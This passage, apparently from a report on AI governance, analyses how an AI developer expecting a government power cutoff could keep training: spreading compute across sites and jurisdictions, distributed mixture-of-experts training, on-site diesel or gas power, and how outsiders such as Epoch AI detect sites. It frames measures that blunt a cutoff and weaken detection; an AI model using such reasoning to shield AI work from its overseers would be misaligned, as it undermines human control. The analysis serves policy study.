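A developer that expected a cutoff would probably spread its work over more sites. With n equal sites, losing k of them leaves

share remaining = (n − k) ÷ n

A project with five equal-sized sites keeps 60% of its compute after losing two, and one with ten keeps 80%. Placing sites under different utilities and governments would help more than adding buildings, because an official who can disconnect one site in a state can often disconnect the rest.

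Training a model across several data centers is harder than training it in one, but researchers are reducing the difficulty. According to *FoMoE* (2026), Google already trained Gemini 2.5 across connected data centers. *FoMoE* proposes a way to train mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their specialized parts, called experts, for each piece of text. Each data center holds some of the experts instead of a complete copy of the model, so the sites need less memory and exchange less data. That could make training across sites easier, but losing one site might remove part of the model until the developer restored it from a checkpoint.

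The industry is still building larger campuses, and the record size for a single site is growing almost as fast as OpenAI's total compute. Developers want large sites because they make it easier to train more capable models, and so far few seem to worry about a deliberate cutoff.

The developer could also prepare by storing more energy. At $4 a gallon, a day's diesel for a one-gigawatt site costs about $6.7 million, less than a quarter of the site's daily revenue. The generators and tanks cost more, but the developer doesn't have to protect every site. In the five-site example, one campus with its own power supply would be enough to keep the large training run going, although a new gas plant typically takes 18 to 24 months to build.

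Many developers are making such preparations for other reasons. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identifies more than 350 campus projects of over 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. The largest proposed in 2025 were AI campuses of several gigawatts that would run on their own off-grid power. Building a power plant therefore doesn't show that a developer expects a cutoff, but it would make a cutoff less effective.

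Much of this construction is visible. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, permits and satellite images, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes an estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger. The same methods can reveal new generators, fuel tanks and pipelines. The power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so a site that Epoch puts at 1,000 megawatts probably has between 710 and 1,400.

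Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and satellite images don't show how full a fuel tank is, who is renting the chips, or where a developer keeps copies of its models. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect large projects to be easy to see for now because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. If developers learn to train such models at smaller, scattered sites, outsiders will have more trouble finding the sites, and each power cut will stop less.
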